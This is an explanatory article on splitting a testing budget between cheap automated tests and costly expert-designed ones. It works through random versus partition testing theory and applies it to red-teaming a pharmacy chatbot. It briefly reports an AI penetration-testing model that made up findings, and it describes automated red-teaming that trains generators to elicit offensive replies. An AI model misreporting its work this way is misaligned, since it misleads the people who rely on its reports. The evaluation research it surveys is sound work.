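# Cheap automated tests or expensive designed tests: dividing a testing budget, from software to AI evaluation

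## The choice and the costs behind it

Suppose a team has $10,000 to test a chatbot before it starts answering questions from a pharmacy chain's customers. The team can have a language model write tens of thousands of questions, put them to the chatbot and have another model judge the replies, or it can hire an expert. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) assumes a rate of $150 an hour for a junior penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's network). At that rate, $10,000 buys about 67 hours, or a little over eight working days. The team can also divide the money between the two, in which case it has to decide how much to spend on each.

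Software engineers have argued about versions of this choice since the late 1970s. AI developers now face it in red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave harmfully or against its rules. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual account of the trade-off. People can find high-value failures, but they explore only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and their work is hard to repeat. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the growing number of products, and the widening range of risks in each, made fully manual testing impractical for Microsoft's red team.

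### Tests, failures and failure types

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and something that decides whether the output is correct. Software testers call the last part an oracle, though "grader" is plainer. A grader can be a rule, a model or a person. A rule is enough to check a function that identifies leap years. The right answer from a chatbot is often a matter of judgement, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

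A test is automated if a program or model, called the generator, produced its input. It is designed if a person, usually an expert, wrote it individually. Both terms describe where the input came from, so "automated" is narrower here than in everyday use. *Architectures of Test Automation* (Kaner, 2000) lists 19 tasks involved in a common kind of "automated" testing, in which a tool replays saved tests through a program's user interface. The tool handles three of them: running the saved tests, recording the results and evaluating them, though a person rechecks every apparent failure. These count as designed tests because people designed them, even though a tool runs them.

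Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated every step of their testing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model generated 500,000 questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text graded the answers. The grader marked 18,444 answers (3.7%) as offensive.

A failure is one test on which the system behaves wrongly. Several failures can come from the same problem, so 18,444 failures may represent far fewer problems. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot uses the adult dosing table whenever a parent gives a child's weight in pounds. A generator that often writes about children and fever might produce 500 questions that trigger this error, each with a different name, weight and medicine. Those 500 failures count as one failure type because they share a cause and a single repair fixes them all. An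 expert who finds four failures with four separate causes has found more failure types.

The example is invented, but the same pattern occurs in real testing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small programmers' utility. All of them came from fuzzers, programs that test software with large numbers of machine-made inputs. The researchers ran every input on 812 successive versions of the utility to see which repair stopped which crash, and traced all but about a hundred inputs to nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two. Three bugs produced about 98% of the crashes. Every fuzzing run found those three, but none found all nine.

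This kind of counting is harder with chatbots, because there is rarely a separate fix for each failure to check the count against. Perez and colleagues grouped their failing questions into 100 clusters by similarity of wording, but they chose the number 100 in advance, so it doesn't show how many types of failure they found.

The failure rate is the share of inputs in a stated population on which the system fails. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, write it as θ = m/d, where d is the number of possible inputs and m is the number that cause failure. Nobody can enumerate the possible inputs to a chatbot, so the population has to be a distribution that specifies which questions are asked and how often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that much published red-teaming doesn't state this distribution, and that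 comparisons between attack success rates then often mean little. For example, the Gopher chatbot failed on 3.7% of the first generator's questions. When Perez and colleagues trained a generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for eliciting offensive replies, the same chatbot failed on more than 40% of its questions. Each figure is correct for its own population of questions, but neither is the rate ordinary users would encounter.

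### What one test costs

The cost of a test has five parts: designing the input, running it, grading the output, checking the failures the grader reports, and containing the system during the test.

Automated tests take almost no work to design. Perez and colleagues typically needed a few minutes to find a prompt that made their generator write about a new topic. Running the tests is cheap when the system only returns a short text, but costs more when it works through a long task. In *AIRTBench* (2025), where models attempt security challenges, the average run cost between $0.13 and $6.70 depending on the model. Grading can easily cost more than generation. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated red-teaming project that spent about $116 in all, scoring every sample with three model graders accounted for 54–72% of the spending, while the cost of generation was negligible.

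Budgets tend to omit the cost of checking results. Graders raise false alarms, and Perez and colleagues advise using an error-prone one only to flag possible failures, which people or other graders then confirm. Failures that the grader misses are a separate problem, because nobody looks at a test that passed. Some checking needs a specialist. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automatic graders partly because judging whether certain replies were really harmful would have taken subject expertise. False reports also waste money before anyone reads them. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, a model working without supporting software cost 2.3 times as much per confirmed finding as the same model with it, and the paper attributes the difference partly to findings the model made up.

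Containment means keeping the system from doing damage during the test. This costs almost nothing for a chatbot that can only reply to users. A system that can run code or send email needs an isolated environment, which someone has to build, monitor and restore afterwards.

These invented figures illustrate the pharmacy team's costs, with a person's time at $150 an hour. The model grader reports a failure on 4% of automated tests, and a person takes two minutes to check each report. The expert spends 54 minutes working out each designed test and four minutes grading it. Half of the designed tests lead to a reported failure, which a colleague takes another four minutes to check.

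| Part of the cost | One automated test | One designed test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | $0.005 | $135 |
| Running | $0.015 | $0.015 |
| Grading | $0.03 | $10 |
| Checking reported failures | $0.20 | $5 |
| Containment | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $0.25 | about $150 |

The cost ratio, c, is the full cost of one designed test divided by that of one automated test. Here c = 150/0.25 = 600, and $10,000 buys either 40,000 automated tests or 66 designed ones. Comparing design costs alone would give a ratio of 27,000, and leaving out only the cost of checking would give 2,900.

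The 40,000 automated tests yield 1,600 reported failures, and checking those costs $8,000 and takes 53 hours of a person's time. Most of the cost of the automated option is therefore human labour. For this reason, *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) suggests generating fewer inputs as one way to save human effort.

Any cost that applies equally to every test brings c closer to 1. If the chatbot could also place orders, and each test needed a fresh isolated copy of the ordering system costing $1, an automated test would cost $1.25 and a designed one $151, so c would drop from 600 to about 121. The team could afford 8,000 automated tests instead of 40,000, but still about 66 designed ones.

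The cost ratio comes from Böhme and Paul's *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), which measures cost in time. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. Both figures include generating the input, running it and checking the result, and the systematic figure also includes analysing the program. If a random test takes 5 milliseconds and c is 3, a systematic test takes 15 milliseconds.

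### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

The team could spend its $10,000 on finding as many types of failure to repair as possible, or on estimating how often the chatbot will fail its customers. Chen and colleagues describe these goals, fault detection and assessment, as the two fundamental purposes of testing. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain why one set of tests seldom serves both. Someone looking for failures should pick peculiar inputs, which don't represent daily use. Confidence in daily use comes only from inputs that follow the operational distribution, the frequencies with which real users present each kind of input, and these may rarely cause a failure.

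Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming began as a source of qualitative information about weaknesses, but that researchers increasingly use it to produce rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to keep red-teaming separate from safety benchmarking because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people have already defined, while their team often has to work out what the harm is.

How the money should be divided depends on the purpose of the tests. Suppose the dosing error affects 1% of the questions that customers will ask, and the chatbot has no other fault. If the team draws 40,000 questions at random from the operational distribution, the standard error of its estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99/40,000), about 0.05 percentage points. With 66 random questions, the standard error is 1.2 points, larger than the rate itself, and the team has a 52% chance of seeing no failures. The expert's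 66 tests are even less suitable for estimating the rate, because the expert chose them for looking likely to fail. If 30 of them do fail, the team can infer very little from that 45% about how often the chatbot will fail for customers. To estimate a rate, the team should therefore spend nearly all the money on representative automated tests and on grading them accurately. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) argues similarly that when one automated break-in attempt costs well under a dollar, an organisation that used to commission a single test can run 100 and report a rate with a confidence interval.

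The same 40,000 questions are poor value for finding failure types. They produce about 400 real failures, all with one cause, so 399 of them add nothing to the list. A better measure for this purpose is the discovery rate, the probability that the next test exposes a new failure type. *STADS* (2018) estimates it with methods from ecology, where the same question arises about unseen species. As a generator repeats the same failure types, its discovery rate falls, and at some point a designed test may be worth 600 times the price of a generated one, especially if the types still missing are the serious ones. The cost of checking also depends on the goal. A team that wants a list of failure types can group similar reports and check one or two from each group, whereas a team that wants a failure rate needs to know what share of all the reports is false.

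Estimation is difficult before release because the pharmacy team has no users and therefore no operational distribution. Chen and colleagues list several objections to relying on one, including that it is often unavailable for new products, that it shifts during use, and that different users have different habits. The team could borrow questions from the chain's telephone line, but the rate it measures would then apply to telephone callers.

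### Random is not the same as automated

An automated test input is one that a program produces. A random input is drawn from the whole set of possible inputs without using knowledge about the system, whether a program or a person makes the draw. A script that draws questions at random from the pharmacy's telephone records is automated, and random with respect to those records. A script that writes one question for each medicine in the catalogue is automated and systematic. People also choose inputs in different ways. One expert might write a conversation for each of the chatbot's rules, another might follow hunches, and a third could test at random by hand, using dice.

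Much of what AI developers call automated red-teaming is far from random. The generator that Perez and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning converged on one pattern that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

This matters because the theory compares random testing with systematic testing, both done by programs. Böhme and Paul assume that the possible inputs fall into groups, and that the inputs in a group either all expose the same error or all expose none. Their random tester draws from all inputs with equal probability and may hit the same group many times. Their systematic tester takes one input from each group, in random order. They compare how long each tester takes to cover a given share of the inputs, and how many distinct errors each finds in a given time. The second comparison corresponds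 to counting failure types. Neither comparison is about estimating a failure rate, so the results don't directly help a team that wants one.

How well the results apply to a human expert depends on how closely the expert resembles the model's systematic tester. The expert is worse in one respect, because two carefully designed tests can easily share a cause. But the expert may be much better in another. The systematic tester doesn't know which groups contain errors, while someone who has seen other pharmacy chatbots fail will start with children's doses. A limit on c that holds for the model could therefore be too generous for one expert and too strict for another.

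## Random and partition testing with the same number of tests

The oldest comparisons of random and systematic testing leave out cost. Both methods get the same number of tests, and the better one is the one more likely to expose a failure. The systematic method is usually partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into groups and draws at least one test from each. The groups might be based on the features listed in a specification or on the paths that inputs take through the code.

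Chen and colleagues trace the argument to two books. In *Software Reliability* (1978), Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended random testing for a program's final tests. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to design test cases. According to *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000), most people sided with Myers because random testing makes no use of information about the program. They had good reason to, since a partition tester covers every feature, while a random tester may miss some. The groups can also target mistakes that programmers often make.

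### The chance of seeing a failure

Let θ be the failure rate, as before, and let n be the number of tests. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ. If the tester draws each input independently, all n tests pass with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

For partition testing, let k be the number of groups. Group i has its own failure rate, θᵢ, and the tester draws nᵢ tests from it. All the tests in that group pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities for all k groups gives the chance that every test passes, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure:

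P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

The probability that partition testing finds at least one failure is usually written 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in group i, nᵢ is the number of tests run in that group, and ∏ means "multiply over all groups". The values n₁ to nₖ add up to n, so both testers run the same number of tests. The groups must not overlap. If pᵢ is the share of all inputs that fall in group i, the overall failure rate θ is the sum of pᵢθᵢ over the groups.

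Under both formulas, the tester can draw the same input twice, which makes almost no difference when there are far more possible inputs than tests. A more serious limitation is that neither formula counts anything after the first failure, so a tester who sees one failure scores the same as one who sees fifty or who finds five types of failure.

The two methods can give very different results. In an invented example, 90% of customers' questions to the pharmacy chatbot concern orders and opening hours, 9% concern adults' doses and 1% concern children's doses. With three tests, the team can either draw three questions at random or draw one from each group.

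If a dosing fault makes the chatbot fail on half of the questions about children's doses, θ is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. Three random tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.995³, about 1.5%. One test per group finds a failure with probability 1 − 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 50%.

Suppose instead that an ordering fault makes the chatbot fail on 1% of the questions about orders and opening hours. The overall failure rate is higher, at 0.9%, and three random tests find a failure 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for one test per group.

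| Fault | Share of all questions that fail | Three random tests | One test per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dosing fault | 0.5% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Ordering fault | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1% |

The partition tester uses a third of the tests on 1% of the questions. This makes finding a failure much more likely if the chatbot fails on those questions. With the ordering fault, two of the three tests go to groups where nothing can fail. Partition testing gives every group at least one test, so its chance of finding a failure is always at least as high as the highest failure rate in any group, which random testing doesn't guarantee.

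### Simulations with a surprising result

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random and partition testing on simulated programs. In Hamlet and Taylor's description of the set-up, each program had 25 or 50 groups of random sizes. Each group had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and a 98% chance of a rate below 4.9%. The partition tester drew one test from each group, and the random tester drew the same number from the whole program. These assumptions seem to favour partition testing, because a single test is almost certain to expose a group with a high failure rate. Partition testing did do better, but not by much. With 25 groups, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 partition tests.

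Arithmetic explains most of this. With 25 groups, the chance that a program has no bad group is 0.98^25, or about 60%. Failures in such a program are thinly spread, so it hardly matters where the tests go. If there is a bad group, it holds about 4% of the inputs on average, and 25 random tests have a 64% chance of hitting a group of that size. So only a small share of programs have a bad group that the partition tester hits and the random tester misses.

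Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, found the many assumptions behind this result difficult to evaluate. He thought partitioning was no use if random tests reached all the groups more or less equally. But if random tests neglected some groups where failures were just as likely, he thought no random sample could give as much confidence as testing those groups separately.

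Five years later he and Taylor looked for conditions in which partition testing would clearly outperform random testing. Their first model had groups of equal size, one test per group, and all the failures in one group. With 50 groups and an overall failure rate of 1%, half the inputs in the bad group fail. Partition testing then has a 50% chance of finding a failure and random testing has a 39.5% chance, so random testing is 79% as effective. At an overall rate of 0.1%, it is 98% as effective. Partition testing does best when there are so many groups that every input in the bad one fails. It is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one about 63% of the time (1 − 1/e). For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that would take 10,000 groups.

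Hamlet and Taylor then took Duran and Ntafos's model and varied the proportion of bad groups, the failure rates of the good and bad groups, the number of groups, and the number of tests in each group. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

They suspected the model was at fault. It produced programs with an average failure rate of about 4%, far too high for released software, and how often a group failed was unrelated to how often random tests reached it. When they made the failure-prone groups harder to reach, random testing dropped to 77% as effective as partition testing in the most extreme case. In another model, random tests seldom reached 24 of the 25 groups. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each of those 24 groups had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. When they cut that chance to 0.1%, random testing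 was significantly better.

Duran and Ntafos had assumed that partition testing depends on homogeneous groups, in which the inputs all fail or all pass. Hamlet and Taylor found that homogeneity mattered much less than expected. Letting the failure rates of bad groups range from 20% to 100%, instead of from 90% to 100%, reduced effectiveness by at most 22%. They concluded that partition testing gains only by putting more tests where failures are likely. A few groups with failure rates well above average help more than many homogeneous groups with ordinary rates.

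That conclusion favours using what people know about a system's weak points over dividing inputs up merely to cover everything. Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the project, or that makes its designer uneasy. Their evidence came from simulations, so the method still needed a trial on real software. Of the methods in this debate, it is the closest to a person designing tests, because a good designer is likely to have these same suspicions.

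### A rule that is never worse than random

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compared the two methods algebraically, where earlier studies had used simulation. As Chen and colleagues explain, the analysis showed that partition testing works well when at least one group has a high concentration of failing inputs. If the failing inputs are in groups made up mostly of passing inputs, and the tester runs too few tests in those groups, partition testing can be many times less effective than random testing. Most of the conditions that Weyuker and Jeng found for partition testing to do better depend on failure rates, which testers rarely know in advance. The exception is when all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. Partition testing is then never worse than random testing, and the two are equally effective if each group contains the same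 number of failing inputs.

Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the result to groups of any size, provided that the tester uses proportional sampling, which gives each group a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs. Because few real partitions have groups of equal size, Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, considered the new result easier to apply. The tester needs to know only the relative sizes of the groups, and gives twice as many tests to a group that is twice as large as another.

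The proof takes a few lines. If group i gets npᵢ tests, they all pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^(npᵢ). The chance that every test in every group passes is therefore:

[(1 − θ₁)^p₁ × (1 − θ₂)^p₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^pₖ]^n

The expression inside the square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. The random tester's pass rate, 1 − θ, is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. A geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the partition tester is never more likely than the random tester to see every test pass. The two means are equal only if every group has the same failure rate.

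Chen and Yu later proved that if the tester knows nothing about where the failures are, proportional sampling is the only allocation that does at least as well as random testing for every program.

The guarantee has a price, which is visible if the pharmacy team runs 100 tests:

| Allocation of 100 tests | Chance of exposing the dosing fault | Chance of exposing the ordering fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
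| Random | 39% | 60% |
| Proportional (90, 9 and 1) | 50% | 60% |
| Nearly equal (34, 33 and 33) | over 99.9% | 29% |

Proportional sampling does no worse than random testing on the ordering fault, but gives up most of the possible gain on the dosing fault. Ntafos (1998), in *On Random and Partition Testing*, made a similar objection, that it makes partition testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing, the weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that partition testing isn't always stronger, and the ordering fault is an example. They also denied having claimed that proportional sampling was the best allocation. They recommended it to testers who have no information about failures and want to avoid a very poor result, and considered it unsuitable for those who would accept more risk for a chance of doing better.

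Tests often can't be divided in exact proportion to group size. With ten tests, the smallest group in the example should get a tenth of a test. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with one test per group and giving each further test to the group with the lowest sampling rate. In the example, the largest group gets eight tests and the other two get one each. The chance of exposing the dosing fault is then 50%, compared with 5% for ten random tests, while the chance of exposing the ordering fault is 7.7% instead of 8.6%. A team with ten tests to run would probably accept that trade.

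Proportional sampling has brought modest gains on real code. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on published programs with planted errors, in which the tester divided the inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests and drew one test from each. This beat random testing by about 7.5% on average. The improvement reached 27% for one program and was statistically insignificant for others. Adaptive random testing is based on the same idea of spreading tests evenly over the inputs.

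A tester who has some idea where the failures are can do better, even without knowing the exact failure rates. Leung and colleagues describe another result by Chen and Yu that requires only a ranking of the groups by failure rate. If the groups with higher failure rates also get higher sampling rates, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to expose a failure. The tester might guess that the more complex functions fail more often. If the ranking is exactly backwards, the expected number of failures is the same as or lower than with random testing. Running one test per group samples children's doses most heavily and orders most lightly, which is the right ranking for the dosing fault and the wrong one for the ordering fault.

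### When the failure rates are uncertain

Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argued in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some published conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. They also measured its strength by the failure rate at which random testing would do equally well. With one test per group, partition testing finds the dosing fault as easily as random testing would if 21% of all questions failed, although only 0.5% do. It finds the ordering fault only as easily as random testing would if 0.33% of questions failed, although 0.9% do.

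Weyuker and Jeng compared the methods for fixed failure rates and found a tie when all groups had the same rate. Testers don't know the rates beforehand, so Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated them as random variables. He assumed that the rates were independent and that every group had the same expected rate. Under these assumptions, partition testing ties with random testing in the worst case and otherwise does better, with up to k times the chance of exposing a failure, where k is the number of groups.

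An extreme case shows why. Suppose each of the chatbot's three groups has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of failing on every question. Partition testing with one test per group finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. Three random tests usually all fall in the largest group, and if that group is sound, the second and third tests add nothing. The overall chance that three random tests find a failure is only 1.3%. If the largest group held practically all the questions, random testing would in effect check only that group, and partition testing would be about three times as likely to find a failure.

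This advantage depends on small groups being as likely to be faulty as large ones. If instead a fault affects 0.5% of all questions and is equally likely to lie anywhere among them, it has only a 1% chance of lying in the group about children's doses. Averaged over all possible locations, one test per group exposes the fault 1.50% of the time and three random tests expose it 1.49% of the time. Gutjahr also found partition testing consistently better in a related model with dependent failure rates, but the difference can be negligible, as it is here. His larger gains are plausible when each group corresponds to a separately built feature, because a rarely used feature can be as badly built as a popular one. They are much less plausible when the groups are arbitrary slices of the input.

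### Bringing price back in

Duran and Ntafos recognised in 1984 that comparing random and partition testing with equal numbers of tests does not settle which method to use in practice. They concluded that random testing would probably cost less per fault found if dividing the inputs into groups took substantial work.

A rough calculation is possible once the failure rates are known. The number of random tests that gives the same chance of success as a set of partition tests is:

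N = ln(1 − P(partition)) / ln(1 − θ)

The break-even cost ratio is N divided by the number of partition tests. If a partition test costs more than that many times as much as a random test, random testing is the better buy. For the dosing fault, random testing needs 139 tests to reach the 50% that partition testing reaches with three, so each partition test can cost up to about 46 times as much as a random one. For the ordering fault the ratio is 0.37, so random testing is the better buy even when both kinds of test cost the same. In Duran and Ntafos's simulation with 25 groups the ratio was 32/25, or 1.28. For 100 proportional tests aimed at the dosing fault it is 1.39, which leaves little money for working out the groups.

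The pharmacy team's automated tests cost $0.25 each, so at a break-even ratio of 46, a partition test is worth up to about $11.50. A script that picks one question from each group would cost far less, while an expert's test, at $150, would cost far more. Even if the expert knew to ask only about children's doses, each question would have a 50% chance of finding the failure, which is worth about 138 random tests, or $34.50. At these prices, an expert is worth hiring to find much rarer failures than this one, or several failure types that random tests would miss.

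Chen and colleagues were wary of including cost in the comparison, partly because it was unclear what a cost factor would mean in a formula for the probability of finding a fault. They cite Weyuker, Weiss and Hamlet, who wrote in 1991 that "an ineffective criterion, no matter how cheap, is a poor choice". This advice is sound when the number of tests is fixed, but it can be wrong when the budget is fixed, because the tester can repeat a cheap, weak test until the combined chance of finding a failure is high.

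Ntafos, however, argued in 1998 that proportional sampling was not cost-effective. In his simulations, increasing the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 raised its chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%. Chen and colleagues replied that any method would show diminishing returns so close to 100%, and that in safety-critical software the difference could be a matter of life and death. Ntafos's figures do show that the 3,900 extra tests may not be worth their cost, but they are little help in deciding which kind of test to use.

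The break-even ratio is also hard to use in practice, because calculating it requires the failure rates that the tests are meant to uncover. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul instead asked how long their systematic tester's analysis could take before random testing became more efficient.

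## How much more a systematic test may cost

Böhme and Paul derived two limits on how long a systematic test can take before random testing does better on average. One applies when the goal is to cover a given share of the inputs, and the other when the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time.

Both limits come from their model of uniform groups, in which a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. A random test lands in group i with probability pᵢ, the group's share of all inputs. The systematic tester tests each of the k groups once, in random order. One test shows whether the program fails on a whole group, so k tests find every error in the program.

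No real method works this well, but the ideal is useful because its limits also apply to weaker methods. If a real method picks groups in the same way but sometimes returns to an old group, random testing overtakes it at an even lower cost per systematic test.

### Why random testing slows down

Coverage is the share of inputs in groups the tester has reached. Böhme and Paul call it the "degree of confidence", but it isn't a statistical confidence level. If a tester reaches 90% coverage and no test fails, the program works on at least 90% of its inputs.

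In n units of time, the systematic tester runs n/c tests and reaches each of the k groups with probability n/(ck). Expected coverage is therefore:

systematic coverage = n/(ck)

On average, coverage grows linearly with the number of tests, whatever the sizes of the groups, so the last test adds as much coverage as the first.

The random tester runs n tests in the same time. All of them miss group i with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, which leaves that group's share of the inputs uncovered. Subtracting these expected losses from 1 gives:

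random coverage = 1 − [p₁(1 − p₁)^n + p₂(1 − p₂)^n + … + pₖ(1 − pₖ)^n]

For equal groups this simplifies to 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. The curve rises quickly and then flattens, because a growing share of tests land in groups the tester has already reached. With 100 equal groups, half the random tests add nothing once the tester has reached 50 groups, and nine in ten add nothing after 90.

Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equal groups, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 80 units, the systematic tester has covered 40% of the inputs and the random tester 55%. Both reach 80% after 160 units. After 200 units, the systematic tester has covered all the inputs and the random tester 87%.

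### The limit for covering a share of the inputs

To cover a share x of the inputs, the systematic tester needs xk tests, which take xkc units of time. With equal groups, the random tester needs about −k × ln(1 − x) units. Setting the two times equal gives the break-even cost ratio:

c = −ln(1 − x)/x

If the groups differ in size, the ratio can be higher, because random tests take a long time to reach the small ones. Böhme and Paul proved that for coverage of at least 63%, whatever the group sizes, it can't exceed about:

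c = 1/(e·x·(1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718

Their proof uses approximations that hold for long test runs. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) bounds the share of a population that a random sample is expected to miss, and this bound leads to the same limit in a few lines. After n tests, a group of size p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected uncovered share. This is never more than 1/(en), because random tests have almost certainly reached a large group, and a small group adds little even if they have missed it. All k groups together add at most k/(en), so the random tester reaches an expected coverage of x after at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic tester needs xkc units of time, which is more than this whenever c is above the limit.

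| Coverage wanted | Break-even cost ratio, equal groups | Upper limit, groups of any size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 98% | 4.0 | 19 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | about 3,700 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants 90% coverage, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to get there faster. That leaves little time to analyse the program before each test. The limit is about 4 times the cost of a random test, while the pharmacy team's cost ratio is 600. Even if the team's expert were an ideal systematic tester, random tests would reach any coverage up to about 99.94% more cheaply.

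The limit depends on the coverage wanted, not on the program, but the analysis behind a systematic test often takes longer for a larger program. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that when it does, random testing must be faster above some program size.

Berend and Kontorovich also worked out which group sizes are worst for random testing. For high coverage, the worst case is one large group and many small ones of equal size. At 99% coverage, the large group holds about 97% of the inputs, and the break-even ratio is about 37.

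### The limit for finding errors

A tester who wants a list of failure types needs a different calculation, because an error in a tiny group counts as much as one in a large group. Let z be the number of failing groups, meaning groups whose inputs expose an error. In n units of time, the systematic tester finds zn/(ck) errors on average. The random tester finds each error with probability at least 1 − (1 − qmin)^n, where qmin is the share of inputs in the smallest failing group. The systematic tester can keep up only if:

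c ≤ (n/k)/(1 − (1 − qmin)^n)

The number of errors cancels out, so the tester doesn't have to know it. When the budget is too small for random tests to have much chance of reaching the smallest failing group, the limit is close to 1/(k × qmin), which is the average group size divided by the size of the smallest failing group. If that group is a hundredth of the average size, a systematic test can cost at most about 100 times as much as a random one. With a very large budget the limit approaches n/k, because k systematic tests find every error.

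The same formulas work for other ways of grouping inputs. Böhme and Paul give an example with execution paths, the different sequences of instructions that a program can follow. Their program has a million paths, and a random input follows the rarest one with probability 1 in 100 million. The tester has one hour to try as many paths as possible. A random testing tool needs 10 milliseconds per test, so it can run 360,000 tests, while a systematic tool tries a new path every time. The formula gives a limit of about 100 times the random tool's time per test, so the systematic tool is worth choosing only if it takes less than about one second per test.

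The systematic tool can take at most one second per test to break even, and the real limit may be much lower. If 99% of inputs follow one path and the others are all as rare as the rarest, a systematic tool that takes one second per test finds about as many paths in the hour as the random tool, 3,600. If all million paths are equally likely, the random tool finds about 302,000, and the systematic tool has to run a test every 12 milliseconds to match it. A tester who knows only the probability of the rarest path can therefore rule out a systematic tool that takes more than a second per test, but can't be sure that a faster one is worth using.

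### Typical break-evens in simulation

Böhme and Paul ran 24,000 simulations to see how close the actual break-evens came to their limits. Every simulated program had 1,000 groups, 20 of them failing. The groups were equal in size in one set of programs and random in size in another. The other two sets used Zipf distributions, in which a few groups are large and many are small. In the more extreme Zipf distribution, the largest group held about 61% of the inputs and the smallest less than a millionth. They ran random testing, systematic testing and a hybrid of both 1,000 times each for every combination of goal and distribution.

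For 99% coverage, the break-even cost ratio did not exceed 7 in any of the four distributions, although the limit is 37. Böhme and Paul concluded that the limit was not very tight. That is true for the group sizes they tried, but the worst case that Berend and Kontorovich describe comes close to it.

The results for finding errors depended much more on group size. In the most unequal distribution, random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Böhme and Paul report that a systematic test could cost up to 100 times as much as a random test and still find at least as many errors. A simple calculation supports this order of magnitude. On average, 150 systematic tests reach 15% of the groups and find 3 of the 20 errors. Random testing found fewer than that in 10,000 tests, so the break-even cost ratio must be above 10,000/150, or about 67.

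With these group sizes, 10,000 random tests cover more than 99% of the inputs but reach only about 13% of the groups. That would be nearly enough for a team that wants to cover its customers' use, but a team that wants a list of failure types would still have most of the groups left to test. The remaining errors are in groups that customers rarely use.

Like Gutjahr's result, this advantage depends on small groups being about as likely to fail as large ones. Böhme and Paul intended small groups to be more likely to fail, so they chose failing groups with a probability proportional to 1 − pᵢ. But pᵢ is tiny for nearly all groups, so size had little effect on whether a group failed.

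### Where the assumptions break down

The systematic tester in the model knows exactly where one group ends and the next begins, but real methods and human test designers can only approximate these boundaries. As a result, they test some groups several times and others never. Böhme and Paul note that a set of tests can exercise every branch and path of a program, and detect every deliberately planted fault, without proving that the program is correct. If a quarter of a method's tests land in groups it has already reached, the most each test may cost drops by a quarter. More analysis would improve the grouping but also make each test more expensive.

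A chatbot may not treat all the inputs in a group alike. It might give the right dose for "my son weighs 40 pounds" and the wrong one for "my 40-pound son". Passing one test therefore doesn't show that the chatbot handles the rest of the group correctly, whether a program or a person wrote the test.

The model also assumes that an input that fails once will fail every time. Böhme and Paul handle programs that behave unpredictably by treating the source of the variation, such as the order in which parallel tasks run, as part of the input. For a chatbot, that would mean fixing the random numbers it uses to choose words, which an outside tester may be unable to do. Suppose each test in a failing group has a 50% chance of exposing the error. Both methods then find errors half as fast, and at first the break-even doesn't change. But after visiting every group once, the systematic tester has found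 only half the errors and has to start again. Rerunning tests whose results vary also raises the cost of both methods.

#### Costs that vary

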